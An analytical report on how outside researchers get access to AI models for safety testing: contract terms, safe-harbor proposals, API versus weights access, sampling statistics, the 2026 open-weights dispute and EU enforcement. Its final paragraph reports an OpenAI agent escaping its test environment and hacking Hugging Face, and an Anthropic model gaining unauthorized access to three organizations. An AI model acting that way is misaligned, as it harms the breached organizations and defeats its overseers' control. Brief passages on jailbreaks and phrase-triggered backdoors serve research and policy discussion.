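One reason for such restrictions is to stop rivals from copying a model through distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The new model gains some of the strong model's skill at a fraction of the cost. A 2025 version of xAI's *Terms of Service* banned distillation by name. A scientist who sends 50,000 automated questions to measure how often a model gives harmful answers may look to the company like a competitor collecting training data.

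Fear of distillation justifies only a ban on training rival models, not a ban on testing safeguards. Similarly, fear of copied seed did not justify banning researchers from measuring how many insects a crop killed.

Preventing misuse is a better reason to restrict access, because people can lie about why they want dangerous information. Having a research job does not prove that a person's purpose is safe. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* concerns people whom the company itself described as researchers.

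In 2026 Anthropic went beyond contract terms to protect its lead. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that the company had planned to covertly limit how well Claude Fable 5 could help competitors develop AI models. After AI researchers objected, Anthropic said it would make the limits visible. A hidden limit is arguably worse for research than a ban, because someone measuring the model's skill at AI development could mistake the limit for a lack of ability and publish a wrong result.

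### A comparison of five companies' terms

In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. They listed each clause of Anthropic's terms, which were the most extensive, then checked the other companies' terms against the list and added any clauses it lacked. They sorted the clauses into 15 categories, such as weapons, privacy and fraud, but did not give a total number of clauses.

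Anthropic had terms in all 15 categories, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in 8 and xAI in 7. These counts are only a rough guide to strictness, partly because the categories came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms. The table also leaves the privacy category blank for Google, although Google's policy at the time banned content that violates privacy rights.

Davidson and colleagues found terms that could restrict particular kinds of research. OpenAI required its "review and approval" for work on national security or intelligence, but they found no direct link to a way of requesting it. Anthropic banned, and still bans, systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. That could stop a social scientist from using Claude to study loneliness in online posts. Rules against passing a chatbot off as a person could affect psychology experiments that compare human and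 AI conversation.

In most of these examples, researchers use a model to study something else. Research on the model itself is the closest parallel to the entomologists' problem, and Davidson and colleagues concluded that the terms would prohibit studies of how to breach a model's guardrails, whatever their purpose.

They read contracts and did not interview researchers, so they could not tell how many projects the terms had stopped. They also found the rules hard to locate, particularly Google's, which were spread over several documents. Companies also change their terms. In October 2026, Anthropic banned "sustained and needless" cruelty to its models (Shanklin 2026, *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*). A researcher testing how Claude responds to hours of insults would presumably argue that the ban does not apply because the test requires them.

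Davidson and colleagues proposed a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight, including research on sensitive topics. Google already says it may make exceptions for scientific work, but Google decides when to grant them.

### The proposal of March 2024

Two years earlier, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) had made a similar request in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposing that AI companies promise not to punish good-faith safety research. Red teaming here means attacking a released system to find its flaws. The idea for this promise came from computer security, where many companies already promised not to sue people who found weaknesses in their software and reported them responsibly.

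The 23 authors compared the policies of seven companies. In the table, "partial" means a company protected some research, usually traditional security research, such as looking for ways into other people's accounts.

| Company | Legal protection for research | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users reasons | Heard appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | No | No | In general terms | No |
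| Anthropic | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | In general terms | Yes |
| Meta | Partial | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Partial | No | No | No |

Cohere had no formal safe harbor but let testers deliberately attack its API if they immediately reported any harmful results. Google and Anthropic have since set up appeals processes.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. It withholds most details to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot check how serious these cases were. It does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. The company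 also added penalties for this kind of research to its terms, warning people who knowingly infringed copyright at its expense that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

Suspensions may have been uncommon. Longpre and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, and they gave no example of an AI company suing a safety researcher. But researchers used the same accounts for their other work, so even a small risk of suspension could deter them. After talking to colleagues, Longpre and the other authors concluded that some people chose milder tests than they thought necessary, or shared their findings only with close contacts. They spoke only to people who had gone ahead with safety research, so their account leaves out anyone who had given up the idea.

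### What each side would promise

The proposal has a legal part and a technical part. Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and waives any terms of service that forbid their work. It also agrees to treat the research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and to make no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Section 1201 prohibits breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, which can include software. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that the research was done in good faith.

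Researchers had some reason to worry about hacking claims. In February 2024 OpenAI asked a court to dismiss parts of a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times, and alleged that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to gather its evidence. OpenAI was defending itself against a large corporate opponent, but a company might describe unwelcome testing by researchers in the same way.

The technical safe harbor deals with account suspensions, because a promise not to sue is of little use to a researcher who has lost access. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers, and would reinstate any it had suspended by mistake. It would offer an access programme with independent review and a transparent appeals process. It would also promise not to limit research because the results might be against its interests, a promise many entomologists had wanted from seed companies.

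In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had listed, avoid harming users or disrupting the service, and promptly report any flaw they found. They would then have to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who came across other people's private data would have to stop, report it and delete all copies.

Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which let each company judge its own critics. Longpre and colleagues considered it essential to end this. In a legal dispute, a court could decide instead. For access to accounts, they suggested letting universities and nonprofit organizations vet researchers, as the University of Michigan had done for a study of Meta's social media data. These institutions would be responsible for any misuse by the people they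 approved. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that companies might choose only a few partners and leave out the more critical ones, the same worry that Elson Shields had about blanket agreements for seed.

More than 100 researchers signed an open letter, published with the paper, in support of the proposal. They signed by name, unlike most of the entomologists in 2009. They may have felt safer because no single AI company controlled everything they studied, and Meta and others offered models that researchers could download and run without an account.

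### Would bad actors claim protection?

Longpre and colleagues said that protection would depend on what people did, which a company or court could examine afterwards. Someone who broke the law, or published a dangerous flaw without reporting it first, would lose the protection. This was their answer to the objection that a criminal caught asking for malware could claim to be doing research.

They also sketched a registration system to make that review easier. Suppose a doctoral student registers a plan to spend March testing whether a chatbot will help write malware. When the company's monitoring flags the account, staff check that the prompts match the plan, that the student belongs to a recognized university, and that the student has followed the disclosure rules. All three hold, so they leave the account open. If the student asks about nerve agents in June, which the plan does not cover,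 the company can suspend the account. The student can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision within about 30 days. The company can suspend an unregistered account immediately.

This is a good answer to the worry that criminals would escape punishment. It is less convincing for the most dangerous information, because a later suspension cannot take back instructions that someone has already copied. But the proposal does not require companies to switch off their safeguards, so an impostor would face the same filters as every other user and gain at most some extra time to try to get past them. Companies can also check who their users are. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, for instance, require API customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use the service.

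The bans do little to stop determined criminals, who ignore the terms. They mainly deter people who want to follow the rules, which leaves attackers freer than researchers to explore a model's weaknesses. The paper still said that the risks needed more study, and conceded that it had not fully addressed the opposing arguments.

Registration that required affiliation with a recognized institution would keep out many impostors, but it would also have excluded an independent artist like Southen.

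### How companies and the government responded

After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection in January 2024 to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The authors called this the closest thing to a full legal safe harbor at any of the seven companies, though they found its scope unclear. Other companies did not adopt protections as broad as the proposal. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

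Researchers also tried to change the law. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201 every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office. A 2023 petition proposed an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. The office recommended against it in October 2024, and the Librarian agreed. The office accepted that such research was valuable, but concluded that the obstacles researchers had described came mainly from companies' terms and account suspensions, not from section 1201. The next round of decisions is due in 2027.

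If the office was right, an exemption would have helped only a little, because a company could still have closed a researcher's account. Seed companies had similarly used contracts to override the research exemption in the Plant Variety Protection Act.

A company also cannot promise researchers that the government will not prosecute them under criminal law. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not charge people for good-faith security research under the anti-hacking law. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs a platform for reporting security flaws, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that this policy did not necessarily apply to all AI research. A test for bias or dangerous advice, for example, may have nothing to do with security in the usual sense.

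### HackerOne's framework

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published its own Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of promises its customers can adopt. A company that does so agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim against them. The promises cover only systems the company owns or controls.

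HackerOne's framework is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. HackerOne did not mention independent review, appeals or the reinstatement of suspended accounts in its announcement, so the framework seems to offer less protection against account suspension, the penalty that researchers had actually experienced.

No frontier developer appears to have announced adopting the framework. HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the framework. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but customers do not have to adopt the safe harbor. OpenAI takes vulnerability reports through Bugcrowd, a competing platform, and Google runs its own programme, so neither has an obvious reason to use HackerOne's wording. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment.

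Anthropic's disclosure policy protects a narrower kind of work. According to CyberScoop, the policy defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and it allows researchers to do only what they need to prove that the flaw exists. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. That is better for researchers than needing Anthropic's approval to publish, but they could still wait a long time if the policy sets no firm deadline.

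### Access by application

Companies also run programmes that give selected researchers permission, free use of a model or special access. OpenAI commissions work from a network of outside red teamers, who apply to join. The company chooses who does the work, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI also takes applications for research on safety and misuse. People working in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply through Anthropic's verification programmes to use its models with adjusted safeguards. These programmes may help a security expert use Claude to examine other software, but that is different from a general right to test Claude itself.

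Applicants depend on the company's goodwill. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that some never heard back, and that there was "a strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped. Some applications may have gone unanswered because staff were overworked, but the effect could still resemble the favouritism that Shields described in the seed industry. A safe harbor would avoid this problem because it would apply to anyone who followed the rules.

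### Where to report a flaw

For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The forms had from 7 to 53 fields, and only 3 of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Researchers who found a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models had to report it to each company separately.

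The team built a shared form with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several independent organizations. A researcher can fill it in once and send the report to several developers, as well as to public databases and bodies that coordinate responses to security flaws. This is useful when a developer is slow to act. Farmers who saw resistant rootworms had no similar alternative to reporting them to the seed company.

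Reporting a flaw does not protect the person who found it, and some tests are illegal whatever their purpose. Producing sexual images of children can be a crime even when the aim is to check whether a model will refuse, but only one of the 12 systems had any guidance on such material.

### What a safe harbor cannot provide

A safe harbor removes a penalty but does not give researchers anything new to examine. Longpre and colleagues described it in 2024 as a precondition for broader research, which would also need earlier, deeper and cheaper access. Outside researchers often want to see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, or to compare the released model with the version before safety training. A company could adopt every promise in the proposal and still show researchers only finished answers. If a chatbot refuses a request, they may be unable to tell whether the refusal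 came from the model or a separate filter.

Like the blanket agreements for seed, the proposal includes no funding for research. A large study can require many thousands of paid queries, and scientists without grants may depend on free credits from the company whose model they are testing.

A safe harbor also would not stop a company from changing or withdrawing a model. Anthropic's consumer terms allow it to modify or discontinue its services at any time without notice. If a company replaces a model halfway through a study, a researcher with full legal protection may still have to start again.

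## What researchers can learn through an API and through model weights

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues set out a taxonomy of what companies can give outsiders who test a model for dangerous capabilities: access to the model, information about it, and time. A company can give a lot of one and little of another. The taxonomy combines them into three levels, AL1 to AL3, and each level includes everything in the one before it.

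| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Questions and answers before release, the model's written reasoning, and versions without safety training or filters | Token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and further training on the evaluator's own data | Full view of the model's internal activity, any kind of retraining, and direct access to the safety filters |
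| Information | The system prompt, topics in the training data, a list of safeguards, and brief statements about the company's own tests | Detailed descriptions of how the company ran its tests | A breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

A token is a word or piece of a word, and a model generates text one token at a time. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the company to the model.

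An ordinary API customer has less access than AL1, because customers get no access before release and usually cannot switch off the safeguards. The invited evaluators who had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had less than AL1, which calls for 20 business days, a figure taken from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now without much security risk. AL3 is more experimental. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried full access to the internals of a closed model (one whose weights the company keeps private).

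Token probabilities let evaluators reach a firm result with fewer trials, which helps when time is short. But extra time cannot always make up for limited access. A model might have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone types a particular odd phrase. Evaluators who can only ask questions could spend another month without typing that phrase. They would have a better chance of finding the backdoor with access to the model's internals.

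### Black-box, grey-box and white-box tests

With black-box access, a researcher sends inputs and reads the answers. That is enough to score a model on a benchmark or look for jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues needed nothing more to find that results on a test of recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) cite that finding in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*

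Black-box tests are good at proving that something can happen, since one successful jailbreak shows that a safeguard can fail. They are much worse at showing that something never happens, because researchers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. They also pose the least security risk, although a version of the model with its safeguards removed would be useful to an attacker.

Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probability a model assigns to each possible next token before writing one. A doctor who wants to know how confident a model is in a diagnosis would need these probabilities, because the confidence figure the model writes when asked may not match them.

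*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses token probabilities to detect changes in the models behind APIs. The team sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the probabilities. These vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the team repeats the request and compares the average results with those from an earlier date. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, they pool the two sets of results and split them at random many times. If random splits rarely produce a difference that large, something has probably changed.

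In trials on small open models, this method could pick up a single step of extra training, although one common, lightweight kind of retraining was harder to detect. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that use only the model's answers.

The team then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model on a particular host, for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints hosted by Fireworks and 11 across 71 hosted by Chutes. The method cannot distinguish retraining from new software or hardware, so some of these changes may have been harmless.

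Token probabilities can also reveal trade secrets. Researchers have used them to work out the size of a model's internal layers and to reconstruct one of its components. That may be one reason these probabilities are hard to get. Only 23 percent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned any.

Grey-box evaluators may also retrain a model on their own data. Safety training can teach a model to refuse without removing the underlying skill, and retraining can show whether the skill is still there. The training data and methods that worked could help an attacker if they leaked.

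White-box access gives researchers full access to a model. They can read its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and change them midway. They can also search systematically for failures using gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the output. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Che and others on models with public weights, in which such methods uncovered harmful behaviour that questioning alone can miss.

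This also matters for a closed model. Its users cannot tamper with its weights, but a thief who stole them could, so a company deciding how carefully to guard the weights needs to know what the model can do without its safety training.

White-box access also carries the greatest security risk, since an evaluator might be able to reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. A company can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting evaluators run tools through a special API, or by having evaluators work on site. Secure enclaves, a kind of protected hardware, could let both sides keep their secrets, but they require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

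### How many clean answers are enough

Suppose a company says its model gives dangerous instructions less than once in 10,000 requests, and an outsider with black-box access wants to check. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the outsider sees no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

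After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials if one fails.

Sending 30,000 requests through an API is feasible when the questions are short. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, reports that classifying 2,000 events with each of five API models, 10,000 requests in all, took about 77 minutes with ten requests running at a time. At that speed, 30,000 requests would take just under four hours.

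Tests of AI agents take much longer because agents carry out long tasks. If each trial lasts ten minutes and the company allows ten at once, a tester running them day and night can complete about 10,000 in a week. If all are clean, the tester can rule out only rates above about 1 in 3,400. In the four weeks that AL1 provides, the tester could complete about 40,000 trials, enough to check the company's figure.

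A test result applies only to requests like the ones in the test. A model could handle 30,000 ordinary requests safely and still fail on most prompts a skilled attacker would write.

Researchers can use token probabilities to calculate the chance of one exact output, such as a password the model should keep secret, without waiting for the model to produce it. The chance is the product of the probabilities of the output's tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. If a four-token password has probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1, the model will produce it on average once in 10,000 attempts. An API that lists only the 20 most likely tokens may not provide the necessary probabilities, because unlikely tokens are often missing from the list.

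The shortcut does not work for finding the total probability of a whole class of harmful outputs, because the researcher would have to add up the probabilities of every output in the class. A model could word instructions for making a poison, for example, in more ways than anyone could list. In practice, the researcher has to collect many answers and judge each one.

### Obstacles for API users

Companies limit how many requests a customer can send, and sometimes suspend accounts, so an outside researcher may never complete 30,000 trials. Companies can also raise prices halfway through a project.

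A model can also change during a study. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months on one task, predicting the band gap, an electronic property of materials. In November 2024, an undocumented update to the API sharply changed one model's accuracy within a day. A similar change could make a safety test out of date, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

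Even when the product behind an API does not change, outsiders may not know what they are testing, because the product can include hidden instructions, filters and web search as well as the model. If a chatbot gets better at arithmetic, its model may have improved, or the company may have connected it to a calculator. Michaelov and colleagues argue that this uncertainty undermines comparisons between closed models, because researchers cannot tell from the results which company has the better model, or why.

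Measures against copying can also hinder research. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October 2026 Anthropic restricted API users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, in order to make distillation harder. The restriction could also prevent safety tests in which a researcher might edit a conversation to see whether a model will continue harmful behavior it appears to have already started.

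Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how often a model's retirement threatens to prevent replication. They looked at 5,242 papers that used at least one of the 50 most popular models, and counted each use of a model separately. In 42 percent of these uses, the company had retired the model before the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

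The 42 percent figure is somewhat less serious than it sounds. Among models with a known retirement date, the average gap between publication and retirement was about 18 months, long enough for another laboratory to repeat many experiments. Most of these papers also used models for medical tasks rather than testing their safety. But retirement is a problem for safety research too, because someone who invents a better test this year needs to run it on the old models to find out whether models have become safer.

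Researchers can also lose access to open models if they rely on someone else's servers. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested eight open models through one commercial host. The host withdrew four of them within ten weeks, so nobody can rerun the study as designed. A researcher who had downloaded the weights could have continued testing the withdrawn models.

### Weights as seed without a bag tag

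Downloading a model's weights is the closest thing in AI to buying seed without a bag tag. Researchers do not have to apply to the developer or explain what they want to study. They can compare rival models and publish the results, and a developer that dislikes the findings cannot take the weights back. Researchers who keep their copy can repeat the experiment years later.

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights are enough to evaluate and compare models reliably, if researchers have the computers to run them. They think this is possible with closed models only in principle, because no company they knew of offered the necessary guarantees about versions. Researchers need the weights to study the mechanisms inside a model, and sometimes also need the training data or code, which developers may not publish.

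Research on open models can also produce tools for studying closed ones. To find out how sensitive their method was, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, ranging from barely changed to badly damaged. They could not have done this with a closed model. But once they knew what the method could detect, they could use it on APIs without special help from the owners.

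A developer could in principle use licence terms to ban research on its model weights, as seed companies did with their seed. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) notes that recent Chinese models differ in their licensing. Even a fairly permissive licence may forbid researchers to pass on their copy, which makes replication harder if the developer takes down the original. Still, a ban on research would be harder to enforce for weights than for seed, because a seed company could refuse to supply next year's seed, while a researcher who has the weights keeps a permanent copy.

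Computing costs exclude more people. The largest model in Sarkar's study has 675 billion weights, which even at one byte each would take up 675 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Researchers can run small models on their own machines, but they usually have to rent servers for the largest ones. The money for this does not have to come from the company whose model they are studying.

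Open models also tend to trail the best closed ones. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that distillation could bring Chinese AI to "within a few months of the US frontier". A few months can matter a great deal when a new model gains a dangerous skill. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), the leading labs do not publish the weights of even their older models, so researchers often cannot study those instead.

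Using an open model to learn about a closed one is a little like testing one company's corn to learn about another's. Some results will carry over, since the plants have much in common, but researchers cannot be sure which. They also cannot use a downloaded model to find out whether the filters and monitoring around a product such as ChatGPT work. For that, they have to test the product itself.

### The dispute over open weights in 2026

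Copies of a model that nobody can take back help researchers, but they also help people who want to misuse it. This problem became a public dispute in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the dispute to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Within days, there were reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models.

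On 24 July, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a letter against restrictions. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell access to closed frontier models, joined the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). More than 270 organizations had signed by 3 August, but Anthropic was not among the early signatories.

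The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts, is mostly about competition and economic growth, but it also argues for outside scrutiny. The signatories argued that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas a broad community of researchers can examine open models, find their flaws and develop safeguards. They also wrote that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, and that modified copies are hard to trace.

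Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use them would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He agreed that open models without dangerous capabilities are valuable to researchers. But he doubted that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worried that a capable model could quickly help someone weaponize a virus, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute.

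Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Critics suspected that such rules would mainly help Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up protecting large companies from competitors. The full headline of journalist Mike Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) adds that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good".

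Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

The signatories have the better case on research, because outsiders can examine an open model far more thoroughly than one behind an API, and Amodei did not deny it. The signatories' safety argument is weaker because it relies on a comparison with open-source software. When someone finds a flaw in a program, its users have good reason to install the fix, but someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to replace it with a safer version. Tests for the most dangerous capabilities therefore have to come before release to prevent harm.

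This makes Amodei's proposal reasonable for the most capable models, especially since he would exempt weaker ones from startups and universities. But whether it would protect research depends on who runs the tests and how strict they are, because a strict rule could leave outsiders with only weak models to download. He also acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part. Otherwise, dangerous models could still spread from there while American developers published less.

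In October, the Manhattan Institute proposed giving AI companies the exemption from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, the companies would release capable open-weight versions of their models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The think tank's main aim was to compete with China, but the plan would also give researchers a steady supply of American models that they could keep.

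Zhou reports that by mid-October the United States had not put Chinese developers of open models on its trade blacklist. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was advancing in Congress. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers in early December to preserve access to open weights.

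## Access that governments require or restrict

In 2009 the entomologists asked EPA to require seed companies to allow research on any product they registered, but EPA did not impose the requirement. The European Union has come closer to such a rule for AI. Under its code of practice, developers commit to letting outside evaluators test their most powerful models before and after release. US state laws on AI mostly require companies to publish information. In the summer of 2026 the US federal government restricted access to several new models by influencing who could use them.

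### Outside evaluators under the European code

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign can follow the code to show that they obey the Act, while others have to show it some other way (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluators. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

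Before releasing a model, a signatory must have it evaluated by independent outsiders as well as by its own staff. The outsiders must not depend on the company for money, operations or management, and the company must not control their conclusions. They need expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience of testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect trade secrets. The code does not specify whether a fee counts as financial dependence, but a small firm that earned most of its income from one developer would be hard to call independent.

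The company must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The company also may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission. Otherwise it could learn what the tests were and train its next model to pass them.

The depth of this access is less certain. Under the code, evaluators should see a model's internal activity, its token probabilities and a version with the fewest safeguards "as appropriate". The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing the risk, whether through "best practice", the "state of the art" or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that developers accept as best. If every developer offered only black-box access, a company could argue that this was best practice.

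Charnock and colleagues tried to make this more definite by matching the three standards to their access levels, AL1 to AL3. They suggest AL1 for a minor update and AL2 for a model with a significant increase in capability. AL3 might suit a still larger increase, or a case where the decision to release the model depends on the evaluation. This would be a sensible way to apply the code, but the code does not require it.

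Under one of two exceptions, a company can skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code appeared. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, create no materially different route to harm, and have no known differences that would materially raise the risk. New frontier models usually outscore their predecessors, so this exception should mainly apply to smaller and cheaper models. The company makes the comparison itself but must justify the result to the EU's AI Office.

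The other exception applies when a company searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. It can then go ahead without one if it takes the extra uncertainty into account when judging the risk. This exception could matter more than the first, because few organizations have both the skills and the security. A company that offered poor terms might also get few applicants.

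### The code's own safe harbor

After releasing a model, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The "similarly safe" exception also applies to this requirement. Signatories choose among applicants but must publish their criteria. Seed companies, by contrast, never told Elson Shields how they chose which universities to sign with.

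The code also forbids legal or technical retaliation against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. Closing an evaluator's account would presumably count as technical retaliation. In return, evaluators may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days (about six weeks) unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The 2024 safe-harbor proposal allowed 90 days.

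As written, this is much of what both the entomologists and the AI researchers wanted. However, the promise covers evaluators a company has accepted, and it is doubtful whether it protects someone who tests a model from an ordinary account. An "adequate number" could be very small. The access is also for studying systemic risks, so a researcher interested in biased hiring advice might not qualify. A scientist who wanted to compare four companies' models without safeguards would have to apply to all four, much as Ken Ostlie needed every seed company's consent for a rootworm trial.

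The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, welcomed parts of the code but asked for later versions to include more detailed guidance on external evaluation and "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators". During the drafting, one industry submission had objected that giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request went far beyond normal practice, in which companies admit selected assessors under strict conditions.

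### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU could not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. According to Gao (2026), in the Chinese outlet Yicai's *EU AI regulation enters "substantive enforcement" stage*, the AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, order corrections and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports a maximum fine of 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This could give outside scientists deeper access to a closed model than most companies would allow, though the Commission would choose the scientists and the question they study.

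A lack of staff may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of legal authority. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that this was the first use of the new powers but did not say which companies had received requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

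In October Virkkunen said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had found them insufficient.

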